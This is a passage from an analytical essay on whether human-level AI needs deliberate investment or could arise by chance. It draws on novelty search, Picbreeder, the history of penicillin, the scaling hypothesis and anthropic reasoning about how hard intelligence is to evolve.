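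Even so, accidents of the right kind should happen more often to people who are trying to build a general mind. They test methods that might produce one, while an advertising firm tests methods that might sell advertising, and these methods only partly overlap. In 2015, hairyfigment doubted that any credible attempt would begin before the profitable programs were well under way, since those openly trying "seem like kooks". This was already out of date, because Google by then owned DeepMind, which had pursued general intelligence since 2010. OpenAI opened a month later.

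But Manfred's argument is that people trying to build a general machine would succeed before people who would only find one by accident. This is no reason to think that the second group would never succeed if the first didn't try. The argument therefore settles very little about whether deliberate investment is *necessary*.

### Why an ambitious objective can mislead

An objective guides a search well only if getting closer to it, by the searcher's measure, is progress. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate how this can fail with a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like the way out but doesn't free them. You escape by pushing them together, which seems to trap them further. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate discoveries that lead to a distant goal stepping stones. A stepping stone may look nothing like the goal, so someone who judges every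 discovery by its similarity to the goal will discard it.

Stanley's historical example is the vacuum tube. People working on electricity and radio developed it, and engineers later used it to build the first electronic computers. In *The Trap of the Objective*, Stanley asked Jim O'Shaughnessy to imagine someone in about 1850 telling a room of brilliant scientists to drop their boring tubes and build a computer. If they had done so, the world would have ended up with neither vacuum tubes nor computers.

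Stanley and Lehman advise searchers to follow whatever seems new or interesting. Stanley argues that this is not random, because people draw on everything they have learned when they judge something interesting, whereas nobody knows much about the circumstances of a distant goal. When the University of Central Florida announced his and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, he called the process "intelligent serendipitous discovery", because the discoverer is usually prepared to make use of what turns up.

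The history of computing partly supports this. Charles Babbage set out to build a general-purpose computer from gears in the 1830s and never finished it. But once vacuum tubes existed, people who set out to build a computer succeeded. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, because it needed artillery tables. An objective seems to be a good guide only when it is nearly within reach. AI in 2026 is close enough to human level that the warning probably applies more to the field's early decades than to its next few years.

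### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley turned their advice into an algorithm called novelty search, which rewards a candidate solely for behaving differently from earlier ones. In their maze experiments, the candidates were small neural networks (programs made of connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) that steered a simulated robot. The search goes like this:

1. Take 250 simple networks and let each steer the robot for a fixed time.
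2. Record where each robot stops. This position counts as its whole behaviour, whatever route it took.
3. Give each network a novelty score, which is the average distance from its stopping point to the *k* nearest stopping points of other robots, past and present.
4. Keep any network whose score passes a threshold in a permanent archive, so that later networks earn little by stopping in the same place.
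5. Breed the highest scorers, with random changes that sometimes add parts to the network, and repeat with the offspring.

The score is (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d<sub>k</sub>*) / *k*. If *k* is 3, a robot with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 scores 2, and one with neighbours at 10, 12 and 14 scores 12. The program checks for the maze's exit only to know when to stop. Robots soon use up the easy ways of crashing near the start, and after that only a robot whose network can steer round a wall will end up anywhere new.

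For comparison, the researchers ran the same algorithm with an objective, rewarding robots for stopping close to the exit, as measured by straight-line distance. A third version scored robots at random. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit, and to solve the harder one, a robot first had to move well away from the exit.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
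| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search also took a third as many trials as objective search, about 18,000 compared with 56,000. In the hard maze, objective search did no better than chance because it trapped robots in a dead end. Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage when they evolved two-legged walkers, which covered an average of 4.0 metres with novelty search and 2.9 metres with objective search.

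The bottom row of the table matters most for human-level machines. With two walls removed, a robot could earn novelty forever by wandering over the empty ground outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. The method needs something to limit the possible behaviours. Walls do this in a small maze, but in most of the space of all possible computer programs, a search could keep finding new behaviours without reaching anything useful.

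A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggested that a better measure of progress would also work, and named A*, a standard route-finding method. Distance measured along the corridors, for instance, would not have drawn robots into the dead ends. This is right about mazes, but measuring along the corridors requires a map, which people lack when a goal is far away. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then refining that solution with an objective.

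### Pictures nobody set out to find

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group launched in 2008, applied the same idea to people. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and chose favourites, and the site bred 15 more from them. Visitors could publish pictures for others to build on. Stanley once began with another user's alien face, hoping to breed more aliens. The eyes drifted down the face until they looked like wheels and the picture became a car. He told Jim O'Shaughnessy that he would never have chosen the face if he had wanted a car.

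Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to find such pictures on purpose. They used six pictures from the site as targets and ran the site's own breeding algorithm 20 times for each. Instead of having people choose which pictures to breed, they scored each picture by its likeness to the target. Each generation had 150 pictures instead of 15, and a run could last up to 30,000 generations.

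| Picture | Generations in the original discovery | Runs that found it again | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that keeps only skull-like pictures discards all of them.

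The two columns of generations measure different tasks, though. Visitors had to find *something* striking, while the automated runs had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, but that people should value such a search for producing interesting things in general. That is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it weakens the case for expecting serendipity to produce human-level machine intelligence, which is a particular result. Luck would reliably produce it only if a great many different paths led to it.

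The breeding method also accounts for some of the failure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient descent, the method that trains language models, reproduces known Picbreeder images well if someone fixes the network's layout in advance. Training toward an objective still has a drawback, which *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the project's web page, shows by altering single numbers inside networks that draw a skull. In the network that visitors bred, one number opens the mouth and another winks an eye, whereas the skull falls apart in the network trained by gradient descent. The visitors' version would probably be much easier to build on.

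Serendipity also needs somebody to recognise the find. Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 making the choices, and judged the human collection more evocative and more diverse, although the two scored similarly on their numerical measures. In one run, all the top-rated pictures were soda-can lids seen from above, each with a perfect score. A person can easily recognise a skull, but the first crude version of a method that eventually produces a general mind may look like an odd program that does nothing well.

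Someone also has to support the people who do the searching. Picbreeder's visitors weren't paid, but university researchers built the site and wrote the algorithms. Stanley says he went into this work because he thought imitating evolution was probably the best way to reach human-like AI, so the case against objectives grew out of research with a very ambitious objective. He and Lehman oppose directing researchers towards fixed targets, but researchers who follow their own curiosity still draw salaries.

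### How long luck takes

Serendipity might be enough but still be very slow. Suppose a human-level machine needs five more discoveries, and at today's pace researchers would take an average of 50 years to make each one by accident. If each discovery is possible only after the previous one, the average wait for all five is 5 × 50 = 250 years.

If the discoveries can come in any order, the wait is shorter. While all five are missing, any of five accidents will help, so the next one comes after 50/5 = 10 years on average. With four missing it takes 50/4 = 12.5 years, and so on:

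50 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 114 years.

The last discovery accounts for 50 of those years, because by then only one particular accident can complete the set. In Stanley's stepping-stone picture, each discovery makes the next possible, which favours the longer figure. The time needed could also differ widely from the average. When the discoveries have to come in order, there is a one in ten chance of finishing within about 120 years and a one in ten chance of needing more than 400. If researchers fail to recognise half of their lucky finds, both averages double.

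Ten times as many researchers, provided they don't repeat one another's work, would cut the average time per discovery to 5 years, reducing 250 years to 25 and 114 to about 11. Moravec made a similar point in his exchange with Hanson. He imagined dismissing all but 10 of 1,000 AI researchers and spending the savings on computers for those who remained. They would have powerful enough hardware in year 14 instead of year 20. But he wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error.

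Relying on chance discoveries still costs money. Moravec put the cost of a researcher with a workstation at $200,000 a year, so 1,000 of them cost $200 million a year and 10,000 cost $2 billion. If the five discoveries must come in order, the smaller group needs 250 years and the larger group needs 25. Both groups spend $50 billion in total, so the larger annual budget only makes the discoveries come sooner.

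The people who fund the work need not have any interest in human-level machines. A company that hires thousands of engineers to improve its translations also raises the chance of a lucky discovery. So human-level machine intelligence has a reasonable chance of arising by luck in a world that lacks only deliberate investment. The chance is much lower if spending on AI products disappears too. If one researcher in a hundred carries on as a hobbyist, with the same luck as before, the average waits become 25,000 years and about 11,400 years. Cheaper computers would help the hobbyists, but they would have to help enormously to make up for the lost researchers.

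### Penicillin

Penicillin, probably the most famous lucky discovery, shows how much work can remain after one. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it had died. He had spent years studying substances that kill bacteria, so he was well prepared to see why this mattered. He published the finding in 1929 but could not purify the active substance in a stable form, and doctors made almost no use of it for the next ten years.

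Turning penicillin into a drug took a funded team. At Oxford, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley used grants to work out how to extract it. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. Only those four were alive the next day. The team's first seriously ill patient, a policeman, began to recover in 1941 but died when the supply ran out. American government laboratories and drug companies then grew the mould in large tanks, and by the Normandy landings of 1944 the Allies had enough penicillin for their wounded. The mass-produced drug came sixteen years after the accident, and most of the progress was made in the last five, when people were spending money to get that result.

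A lucky discovery in AI might need less help, because a trained program is easy to copy. But someone who found the right method at home might see only a small model that worked slightly better than expected, and would need far more computing power to find out what the method could do. Fleming mostly turned to other work when he reached a similar point.

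## The case that human-level AI takes money aimed at it

Some writers think that human-level AI needs backers who want that particular result, as penicillin did. Florey's team at Oxford worked on penicillin because they wanted a drug, and they found people who would pay for one. The writers disagree about why AI needs such backers. One group holds that research on narrow problems does not lead to general intelligence, so somebody has to study generality for its own sake. Another holds that the method is fairly simple but works only at a scale that nobody would pay for without believing in the goal.

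### Why narrow successes might not add up

In the early 2000s, most AI researchers built programs for a single kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. Pennachin and Goertzel called this narrow AI in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They wanted a separate field for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can solve varied problems in many domains. Their book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), opens with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's complaint that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

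Pennachin and Goertzel accepted that work on narrow AI helps to some extent. But they objected that the best way to build a mental ability on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. A chess program, for instance, can store the board in a form that suits only chess and then search millions of moves. None of this helps it explain a move to a beginner or notice that the beginner is a child who wants to win, so an engineer who wants those abilities too has to start again.

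Pennachin and Goertzel also did not think that engineers could finish the separate programs and then connect them. Programs built on different principles cannot easily share knowledge, so the designer needs a common way to represent it from the start. In their own project, Novamente, they had to reinvent most of the ideas they borrowed. Moravec's figure of 192 trials for a machine built in stages left out the work of fitting the stages together, which they considered the difficult part.

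The history of the field gives this case mixed support. Cyc began in the mid-1980s as an attempt to create true AI by writing down all of common sense in formal logic, but it soon drifted from that aim. Soar began as an attempt at a unified theory of thinking and became a tool for experiments in cognitive science. One would expect such drift if nobody protects the general aim. But Japan's Fifth Generation project had both a general aim and government money, and it still failed. Pennachin and Goertzel blamed its lack of a theory of mind.

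### McCarthy's case for basic research

John McCarthy, who had doubted in 1976 that faster computers would be enough, argued in his *First AAAI presidential message* (1983) that human-level AI needs "fundamental conceptual advances" and that too few people were looking for them. He blamed a 1970 law that made the Pentagon justify its research by military use, and suspected that chances to make money had drawn some researchers away. He also thought researchers neglected the fundamental problems partly because nobody could say exactly what they were. A change of policy would not fix this, and customers cannot order solutions to such problems the way they can order a program that reads handwriting.

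McCarthy thought competition and commerce also limited what researchers could learn from their successes. Geneticists study fruit flies to learn how heredity works, and he had hoped researchers would use chess to learn how intelligence works. Instead, the prizes went to programs that searched more positions. McCarthy (2007) compared this to geneticists holding fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them. In an earlier lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he complained that the demand for usable results had led people to redefine AI so that humans still did some of the work a human-level program should do.

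McCarthy had a small investment in mind. He wanted researchers with time to think about common sense, and he believed the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. The AGI field was also small, and one rich donor could have paid for everyone at its first workshop in 2006. Wang (2007) recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates, that about 40 people attended.

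### Bigger neural networks

In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether more of the same, such as bigger neural networks, would produce human-level AI, and answered "No." In 2020, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3, a bigger neural network that it had trained only to predict the next word of internet text. Yet GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples of each.

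Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), explained how a task as dull as predicting the next character could teach a model so much. A model's score is the average number of bits it needs to correct its guess. Random guessing needs 8 bits. A model that has learned how common each letter is needs about 5, and one that knows words and punctuation needs 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, a model's sentences begin to make sense, and people need about 0.7. The last part of the gap between models and people comes from rare mistakes, such as writing that ice cream will melt in a freezer or forgetting that a character has died. To stop making them, a model has to learn about freezers and death, and eventually how to reason.

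Pennachin and Goertzel were right that combining specialised programs would not produce general intelligence. Developers replaced separate translation and summarising programs with one general model, rather than building that model by connecting them. But GPT-3 worked even though it was no more based on a theory of how the mind works than the Fifth Generation project was. Pennachin and Goertzel had allowed for something like this when they wrote that AGI might arrive by methods "totally unrelated" to those in their book.

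In the February 2026 version of his introduction, Wang replies that AGI and language models are not the same thing, and that demonstrating an ability once does not establish it across most cases. Models still have trouble inventing research methods, so a concept may still be missing. But this has quickly become less likely, and McCarthy's answer about neural networks was wrong at least for language and mathematics. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts are poor judges of when AI will arrive. McCarthy sensibly offered a range of 5 to 500 years, but he was no better placed to know what the machine would need than when it would arrive.

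A better reply is that next-word prediction was never narrow AI, since no customer wants to know the next word of a random web page. According to Gwern, OpenAI chose such simple methods because its leaders expected them to produce general ability at a large enough scale. Wang's list of strategies for AGI includes a similar one, starting with a single technique and extending it step by step. So perhaps somebody did have to aim for generality, but could do it by choosing broad data and a large network instead of designing a mind. The conclusion that deliberate investment is needed would then still hold, but the investment would have to pay for computers.

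### The scaling hypothesis and conviction

According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers who have a suitable kind of network need only train increasingly large versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on a lot of varied data. Gwern thinks even the older recurrent networks would probably have worked, at greater cost, so it is hard to name the conceptual advance McCarthy was waiting for.

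The evidence for the hypothesis in 2020 was a curve. Researchers at OpenAI had found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute grows. Gwern used the formula

loss = 2.57 × *C*<sup>−0.048</sup>,

where *C* counts days of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. GPT-3 took 3,640 such days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A model with a thousand times as much compute should reach about 1.24. The curve did not reveal what a model with a loss of 1.24 could *do*, and Gwern knew of nobody who could say. A funder therefore had a good forecast of a number that no customer cared about, and no forecast of the abilities that might be worth paying for.

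Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who said that the ideas already existed and that the field lacked data, computing power and "conviction" that the combination would work. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, which Google could easily have paid. Gwern argues that it didn't because Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, was too practical and focused on the short term. DeepMind did want AGI, but expected to find the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module. Five months after GPT-3's announcement, Gwern could find no other model of its type larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had a tenth as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3.

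Some well-informed people looked at the same evidence and expected little from larger models. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* conceded that people would make wonderful things with them, but predicted that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That was a reasonable opinion in 2020, and someone who held it would not have paid for a model a thousand times larger.

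### Costs that cannot be split

Conviction matters most when a cost is indivisible, meaning that paying half of it gets the buyer nothing of what they wanted. Suppose ten firms each have a tenth of GPT-3's compute. By the formula above, each would train a model with a loss of 1.94. Together they would spend as much as OpenAI did on GPT-3, but none would reach its loss of 1.73. If some valuable ability appears only when the loss drops below 1.8, none of the ten models would have it.

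The loss falls smoothly, with no such threshold, but abilities might have one. Gwern suggests a mechanism. A small network that has seen a few thousand sums does best by memorising them. As the number of examples grows, memorising takes up more of the network, until it takes less capacity to predict the answers with a general method for addition. The model may then learn real arithmetic quite suddenly.

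A funder who faces an indivisible cost should pay if

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the ability appears, *V* is what it would be worth and *C* is now the cost in dollars. If a training run costs $500 million and success would be worth $10 billion, the run is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance above 5%. A believer who thinks it is 20% expects a return of $2 billion. A sceptic who thinks it is 1% expects $100 million and keeps the money. Ten sceptics with $50 million each could afford the run between them, but they have no reason to pool their money unless they change their minds.

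If the same $500 million instead bought ten stages at $50 million each, and every stage produced something that sold for $60 million, a firm could complete all ten without having any opinion about the final result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, lists precedents for huge spending on AI in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). They include both all-or-nothing and staged projects. The Apollo programme, which, like the Manhattan Project, took up to 0.4% of American GDP in its peak years, could not land anyone on the Moon with a half-built rocket. Private investors spent about 40% of a year's GDP on Britain's railways between 1841 and 1850, and a railway company could start selling tickets once its line reached the first town.

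### The price of the largest computers

Aschenbrenner expected AI to need spending on the scale of these precedents. He estimated the size of the largest cluster (a group of chips that train one model together) by assuming it would grow about tenfold every two years.

| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
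| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The early part of the trend held up. His growth rate implies about 316 megawatts in 2025. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the largest single cluster running that September at about 300 megawatts.

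Aschenbrenner thought that AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, and he explained why a developer cannot avoid that cost by renting. People often said that GPT-4 cost $100 million, which is roughly the rent on its chips for three months. He put the figure at $500 million, because nobody rents out one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and because the developer also needs it for trial runs and failures. A firm with a small budget therefore cannot rent one of the largest clusters for a short time, and somebody has to commit to the whole machine.

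OpenAI's account of its finances follows the same pattern. OpenAI (2024) wrote that its founders at first thought ideas mattered more than large computers, and that it raised $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investors' money. By the end of 2024 it needed "more capital than we'd imagined". A few months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI shakes up corporate structure with goal of scaling up AGI investment*. OpenAI made these statements while defending a change in its legal structure, so it had good reason to stress how much money it needed. Still, its estimate rose more than tenfold in six years, so even people who believed AGI could be built did not know at the start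 how much it would cost.

The same account is evidence against treating the whole cost as indivisible. OpenAI never had to raise the full amount at once. It explains that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it reached AGI, so it built its first product. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote in 2024 that every tenfold increase in investment so far seemed to have brought the necessary returns. Each training run is indivisible, but a developer can pay for a series of runs in stages. It then needs conviction only for the runs that cost more than the earlier ones can justify. Aschenbrenner called the boom "investment-led" because developers must order chips long before the resulting models earn anything. He expected investment to keep outpacing revenue as long as the previous order of chips paid off.

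### Waiting for the price to fall

Even an indivisible cost may not stay high, because any given level of performance gets cheaper each year. A firm with an ordinary budget could eventually afford what only a believer in human-level AI would pay for today. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing each year. Together these would cut the cost by a factor of about 4.3 a year, so a $100 billion project would cost $100 million in just under five years, and funding it at today's price would bring it forward by only about that long.

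Gwern answers that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before." Engineers find savings by working on a model they can run and measure. Believers also pay many of those engineers, so prices would fall more slowly without that money. The wait would be about 12 years if algorithms improved at a quarter of Aschenbrenner's rate, and 23 years if they did not improve at all.

Believers also show everyone else that their approach can work. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway there. GPT-3 had this effect. Gwern noted in *scaling hypothesis revisited* that by May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions, and Google's laboratories had made scaling a priority. Once they had OpenAI's example,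 they took less than two years to be convinced. It is much harder to say how long they would have taken without it.

Companies also don't have to train bigger models when training gets cheaper. A translation company could get the same quality for less each year and keep the savings. Competition makes this unlikely, because customers would leave for a rival that spent the savings on better translations. Gwern mentions that Google Brain experimented with very large models mainly because it hoped to use them in Google Translate, so a firm can have reasons to scale up that have nothing to do with AGI. But those reasons last only as long as customers notice the improvement. If translations became good enough for nearly everyone, and firms cut their training budgets as fast as prices fell, their models would stop growing and would not reach the threshold.

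## Whether our existence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve

People who expect ordinary engineering or luck to produce a human-level machine often point out that evolution produced human intelligence without a plan. Moravec, for example, thought that building such a machine by trial and error had to be feasible because evolution needed no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments. But he counted only the experiments on Earth, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded. If life on each of a billion other planets went through as many experiments without producing a mind like ours, evolving one is about a billion times harder than he estimated.

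### The evolutionary argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that within centuries we will have a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a lack of desire to build one. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster.

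Chalmers noticed that an opponent could object that evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, and that engineers can't plan on being that lucky. He therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim about evolution in both premises. This makes it harder to deny that we could repeat what evolution did. But the claim about evolution is no longer a plain fact of biology, because it now also denies that our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers thinks it is still plausible, but he gives no evidence about how lucky they were.

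Two years later, Shulman and Bostrom broke the argument into smaller steps. They called this version the argument from problem difficulty, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
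4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

They accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Their doubts are about the two in the middle.

Premise 3 links evolution to engineering, and nothing in biology can establish it. One reason to believe it is that AI researchers are good at finding clever methods, but the evidence for that has to come from what they have achieved. Too much confidence in researchers would also make the argument pointless, because if they can solve problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution, it doesn't matter how difficult it was for intelligence to evolve.

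Most of Shulman and Bostrom's paper is about premise 2. The idea of replaying evolution on fast computers depends on it as well.

Premise 4 was harmless in the original argument, which was about whether engineers could build such a machine. For the question of this report, it assumes much of what is in dispute. A task can be well within engineers' abilities and never get done because nobody pays for it, so even proving the first three premises would not settle whether the work needs deliberate investment.

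### What every civilisation would observe

Shulman and Bostrom's two accounts of evolution show why premise 2 is doubtful. Under Non-hard Intelligence, evolution takes a smooth path to intelligence and succeeds on most planets with life, while under Hard Intelligence it needs luck and succeeds on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Under both, scientists on any planet would find that evolution had produced intelligent life there.

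Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The probability of our observing that intelligence evolved is 1 whether it is easy or hard to evolve, so this observation favours neither hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, everyone in a survey of lottery winners would have bought a winning ticket, whether the odds of winning were one in ten or one in ten million.

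The same bias affects everything that had to happen before we could exist, including the origin of life, the first nervous systems and perhaps the layout of the solar system. Any of these could have been very unlikely, and we would still find it in our past.

### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what people can learn from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How probable is heads?

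Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to get a low number. If it landed tails, your chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. The probability of heads is therefore

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

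The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Seeing a low number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

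| | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After seeing a number from 1 to 10 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) supports the objection to premise 2. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. We therefore cannot infer from our existence whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

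SSA does let us learn from things that we could have existed without. Suppose we start out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely: that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours, or that it evolves on all of them. Bats on Earth echolocate, and people could presumably have evolved without bats. This evidence makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

### Why SIA makes intelligence easy

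Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by 10<sup>1000</sup>. If biologists then found evidence that favored Hard Intelligence by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>, Non-hard Intelligence would still be ahead by a factor of 10<sup>976</sup>.

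Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA at first favours the view that intelligence takes billions of years to evolve but does so fairly often, and that some barrier stops civilisations from spreading. This is because SIA counts only observers who see what we see. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few observers would live on a planet as old as Earth. If it were common and spread between the stars, someone might have settled here before us. SIA also makes it more likely that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could be very numerous. This changes the details, but civilisations must still be common enough to run the simulations, so the probability of Hard Intelligence remains negligible.

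Some people count this result against SIA, because a rule about observers seems to settle a question in biology without fossil evidence. More strangely, SIA requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. Finite numbers cause trouble too. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, imagine a theory that every planet has 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> copies of itself on "other planes". Under SIA, that many observers would outweigh almost any doubt about the theory.

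SSA also has a weakness, because its answers depend on the reference class. If the class in God's Coin Toss includes only people who have learned that their room is one of the first ten, the probability of heads falls from 100/101 to one half. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class. Adding SIA makes the choice irrelevant, which is a real advantage.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a different objection to the selection effect, made by Whitmire. It concerns the origin of life, but the reasoning would apply equally to intelligence. Scientists often test a theory against facts they already know by asking how probable the theory made those facts beforehand. Whitmire applies this test to life on Earth, arguing that before life began here, it was much more likely to begin if life starts easily, so its presence is evidence that it does.

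Whitmire is right that old facts can be evidence, but nobody picked out Earth in advance. If life had begun on another planet instead, its inhabitants would make the same argument about their own. Treating Earth as if someone had chosen it beforehand multiplies the odds by the ratio of the chances per planet under the two hypotheses, which is the same shift that SIA produces. Deciding which fact we have observed therefore involves the same choice between SSA and SIA.

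I see no decisive argument for either SSA or SIA, so someone who is unsure can give some weight to both. Suppose you initially consider the two scenarios equally likely and give the two rules equal weight. SSA leaves the probability of Non-hard Intelligence at 50% and SIA raises it to nearly 100%, for an average of about 75%. This is encouraging for the evolutionary argument but far from conclusive. A better estimate requires biological evidence, which can make much difference only under SSA.

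### Carter's coincidence

Observers must find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but they could find that it evolved early or late, so its timing is one kind of evidence that this selection effect does not remove. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, was struck by how late intelligence evolved on Earth, about halfway through the Sun's expected ten billion years. More recent estimates suggest that the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion years, so intelligence took about 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years available.

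Carter, a physicist, saw no reason for those two numbers to be so close, since genes and mutations set the pace of evolution while nuclear reactions set the lifetime of a star. The typical time that intelligence takes to evolve could be almost anything. Suppose we spread our belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> years. Only one of the 14 tenfold ranges, from one to ten billion years, matches the life of a planet. The three shorter ranges are hard to reconcile with our late arrival, since intelligence should have appeared much earlier. We can't rule out the ten longer ranges, because observers exist only on the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time. Most of our belief therefore goes to times far longer than a planet lasts.

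The share of survivors that are longer than the life of a planet depends on where we end the ranges. If we had ended them at 10<sup>12</sup> years, it would be only two out of three instead of ten out of eleven.

Carter concluded that our evolution included at least one very improbable step, but probably no more than two. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

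### Counting the hard steps

Writers after Carter call such an innovation a hard step if its expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. A simple model shows how the dates of events on a planet limit the number of hard steps. Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps, which must happen in order, and the planet is habitable for *T* years. Once the step before it has happened, each step has a small, constant chance of happening per year, which is *r*<sub>1</sub> for the first step, *r*<sub>2</sub> for the second, and so on.

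1. The chance that a single step happens within *t* years is about *r* × *t*.
2. If the steps could come in any order, the chance that all of them happened within *t* years would be about *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r<sub>n</sub>* × *t<sup>n</sup>*.
3. Only one of the *n*! possible orders is the right one, so we divide by *n*!.
4. We then consider only the planets that finish within *T* years. This means dividing by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*.

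The chances per year and the *n*! cancel, leaving

probability of finishing by time *t*, given success = (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For Earth, *t*/*T* is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

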